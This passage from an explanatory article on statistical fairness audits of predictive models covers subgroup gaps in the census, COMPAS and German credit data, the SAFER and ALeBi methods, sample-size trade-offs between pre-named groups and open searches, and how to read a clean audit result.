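| Census income | about 40,700 | 220.7 | 61.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2,483 | 35 | 27.3 |
| German credit | 500 | 31.1 | 0.3 |

The German model may be fair, but the test was unlikely to detect unfairness. The true positive rate depends only on people with good credit, and the test data included about 350 of them. Sample size doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets, since COMPAS had far fewer people than the census data but a much higher share of significant gaps. The census audit also divided people more finely, by four attributes instead of three.

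The 61 census gaps represent fewer than 61 separate problems because the subgroups overlap. Women, Black women and Black women under 25 each count as a subgroup, so one large gap can appear in several of them. The 35 COMPAS subgroups include both Black defendants and white defendants, each compared with everyone else. The data set has only those two races, so the same gap is counted twice. A significant gap can also mean that a subgroup has a higher true positive rate than others, so the number of gaps is not the number of disadvantaged groups.

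The paper also shows that correcting gaps that may be noise can make a model's predictions worse. Its training method, SAFER, mostly ignores a gap until the evidence for it is strong. On the German data, it kept the model's log loss at about 0.53. Without that evidence threshold, the loss rose to about 0.69, no better than predicting a 50% chance for everyone. But SAFER leaves real gaps uncorrected when the subgroup is too small to provide strong evidence.

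### Choosing which cases to query

An outside auditor may be able to query a company's model only a limited number of times. With 1,000 queries split evenly between two groups, each approved about half the time, the margin of error for the gap in approval rates is about six percentage points. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to estimate such gaps more efficiently by choosing which queries to send.

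The ALeBi method starts with a pool of people already sorted by protected group. Each query contains one person from each group, and the company reveals only how the model's decisions about them differ. The auditor keeps track of every pattern of differences that fits the answers so far, and asks next about people on whom those patterns disagree, because the auditor already knows the answer wherever they agree.

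After 1,000 queries on three standard data sets, including COMPAS and German credit, ALeBi's estimates were generally much closer to the truth than those from random sampling. Its advantage over an earlier active method was less useful. On COMPAS, both methods had errors below a hundredth of a percentage point.

Ajarra and Basu also simulated a company that falsifies answers to hide a disparity. In one test, each answer had a 40% chance of being attacked. The error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points for a version of ALeBi that repeats similar queries, but from zero to 7.4 points for an auditor who tried to reconstruct the whole model.

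ALeBi needs attribute labels and measures demographic parity, not error rates. It also can't add members to a small group. If the pool contains only 25 people from a group, the auditor can learn exactly how the model treats them and still know little about how it treats other members of the group. ALeBi also ranks features by the size of their associated gaps, which is another search. Noise can make such gaps look large, so an auditor should check the highest-ranked ones on new data.

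### Naming groups in advance or searching openly

An auditor who names ten groups before looking at the results needs about 140 people in a group to detect the 20% error rate in the earlier example. One who tests 1,000 slices needs about 240. Naming groups in advance therefore gives more power for each group, and a significant result is easier to defend because the auditor didn't choose the group after seeing its error rate. The advantage disappears if the auditor tries many attributes, age bands and metrics and publishes only the worst gap. Crossing every attribute has a similar effect, so an attribute-based audit of 221 subgroups needs the same kind of correction as a search through slices.

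A search covers groups that nobody thought to name, but each finding has to meet a higher standard or survive a second test.

An auditor with attribute labels can test both the ten named groups and the 1,000 slices by dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm between them before seeing any results. If each set gets half, the required sample sizes rise only slightly, from about 140 to 155 people for the named groups and from about 240 to 255 for the slices.

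### What a clean result means

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find no disparity for three reasons: none exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. They demonstrated the second with synthetic patient records. Their tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong columns, it identified none of the 48 cases where the model caused the disparity and gave no warning.

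When an attribute-based audit finds no significant disparity for a large named group, that can be strong evidence that any gap is small. If a model's error rate is 10% for everyone else and 10.5% for a group of 2,500 people, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so a gap of more than two points is unlikely. For a group of 25, the margin is about 12 points, and the model could be wrong about its members twice as often as about everyone else without the audit detecting it. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences in false negative rates between their 32 subgroups, but concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question. Even a precise result applies only to the groups audited.

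A search that finds no significant gaps in the slices it examined covers more groups but usually provides less evidence about each. The correction for multiple tests may have kept a moderate gap in one of those slices from reaching significance. The search also cannot detect a gap between two groups that fall within the same slices, however large the sample.

Either kind of auditor can make a clean result more useful by publishing the smallest gap that the audit would probably have detected. In the simulations, that gap was about 37 and 47 percentage points for the two public benchmarks in the JANUS study, so a reader would know that the audit could easily have missed a gap of 20 points.
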